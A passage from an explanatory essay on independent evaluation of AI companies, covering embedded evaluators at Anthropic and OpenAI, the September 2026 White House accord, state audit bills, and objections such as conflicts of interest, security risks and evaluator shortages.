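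The best choice of evaluator depends on the job. Internal teams are the only practical choice for scoring the many versions that an improvement loop produces each week. An outside body can keep the final test, the count of runs and the checkpoints of the log while knowing few of the company's secrets. Embedded evaluators are most useful for questions that no fixed test can answer, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research. Contracted auditors suit routine checks against a written standard, and a public institute is better placed to hold results that rival companies would not share with one another.

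### Commitments and laws

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. Having several organisations would help, because one could check another's reading of evidence that the public can't see.

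METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic don't fulfil the commitment, though they look like an early example. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, described that work as separate from the embedded evaluators and said it had begun well before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The investigation at OpenAI came before Altman's pledge. Neither case shows what will happen when an embedded evaluator wants to publish something its host would rather keep private.

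The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that chose a lenient auditor, or none, would face no penalty under it.

Two state measures, Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405, address AI audits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Such a register would make it easier to identify auditors and see whether anyone has complained about them, but it wouldn't by itself give them access to a company's unreleased models or the right to publish their findings.

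### Objections to outside evaluation

The most obvious weakness of outside evaluation is that a company can stop giving access to evaluators whose reports it dislikes. METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

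Publishing the terms of access, as METR does, lets readers judge how much freedom an evaluator had. A written agreement could also fix the length of the engagement in advance, list the data the evaluator will receive, and require the company to explain each refusal. Only a law can guarantee access to a company that doesn't want to be examined. US law already lets air-accident investigators inspect a crash without the airline's permission.

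Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR relies on donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and tokens from the companies it evaluates. Credits for running a model are arguably worth much less to an evaluator than cash, since they mostly cover the work itself, but a small organisation might still find $400,000 of credits hard to replace. Public or pooled funding could buy the credits instead. For paid auditors, a third party could choose the auditor and collect the fee.

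The opposite conflict is also possible, since people who work on AI safety may expect to find danger. In the Anthropic case, the investigators don't seem to have set out to find the result they got. According to the same commentary that quotes Cotra, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Every outsider with access also adds a security risk, because a leak of unreleased models or training methods could help other developers move faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish gave this as a reason for the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

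This is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against letting evaluators see it. Investigators can work on the company's premises and machines, and a second group could review the same evidence there and publish only whether it agrees. Secure hardware can handle narrower questions, such as which model got which score, without exposing the model. But a company's judgement about what is too dangerous to publish is hard to separate from its commercial interest, so someone else should also review the redactions.

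The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve. METR alone published at least seven pieces of work with AI companies between March and September 2026, which makes the field dependent on one organisation's methods and mistakes. At OpenAI, three people had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyse and had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR also used most of its free Anthropic tokens for data analysis. If evaluators use a company's own models to read that company's records, they reintroduce a version of the biased-judge problem that outside evaluation was meant to avoid.

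If companies published the same metrics in the same format, as Chan and colleagues propose, evaluators could spend their time checking figures instead of assembling them. They could also run the analysis with models from two different companies and have people read a random sample of the transcripts. The sample can be fairly small. If 7% of transcripts contain a particular problem that a careful reader would recognise, a random sample of 60 has about a 99% chance of including at least one.
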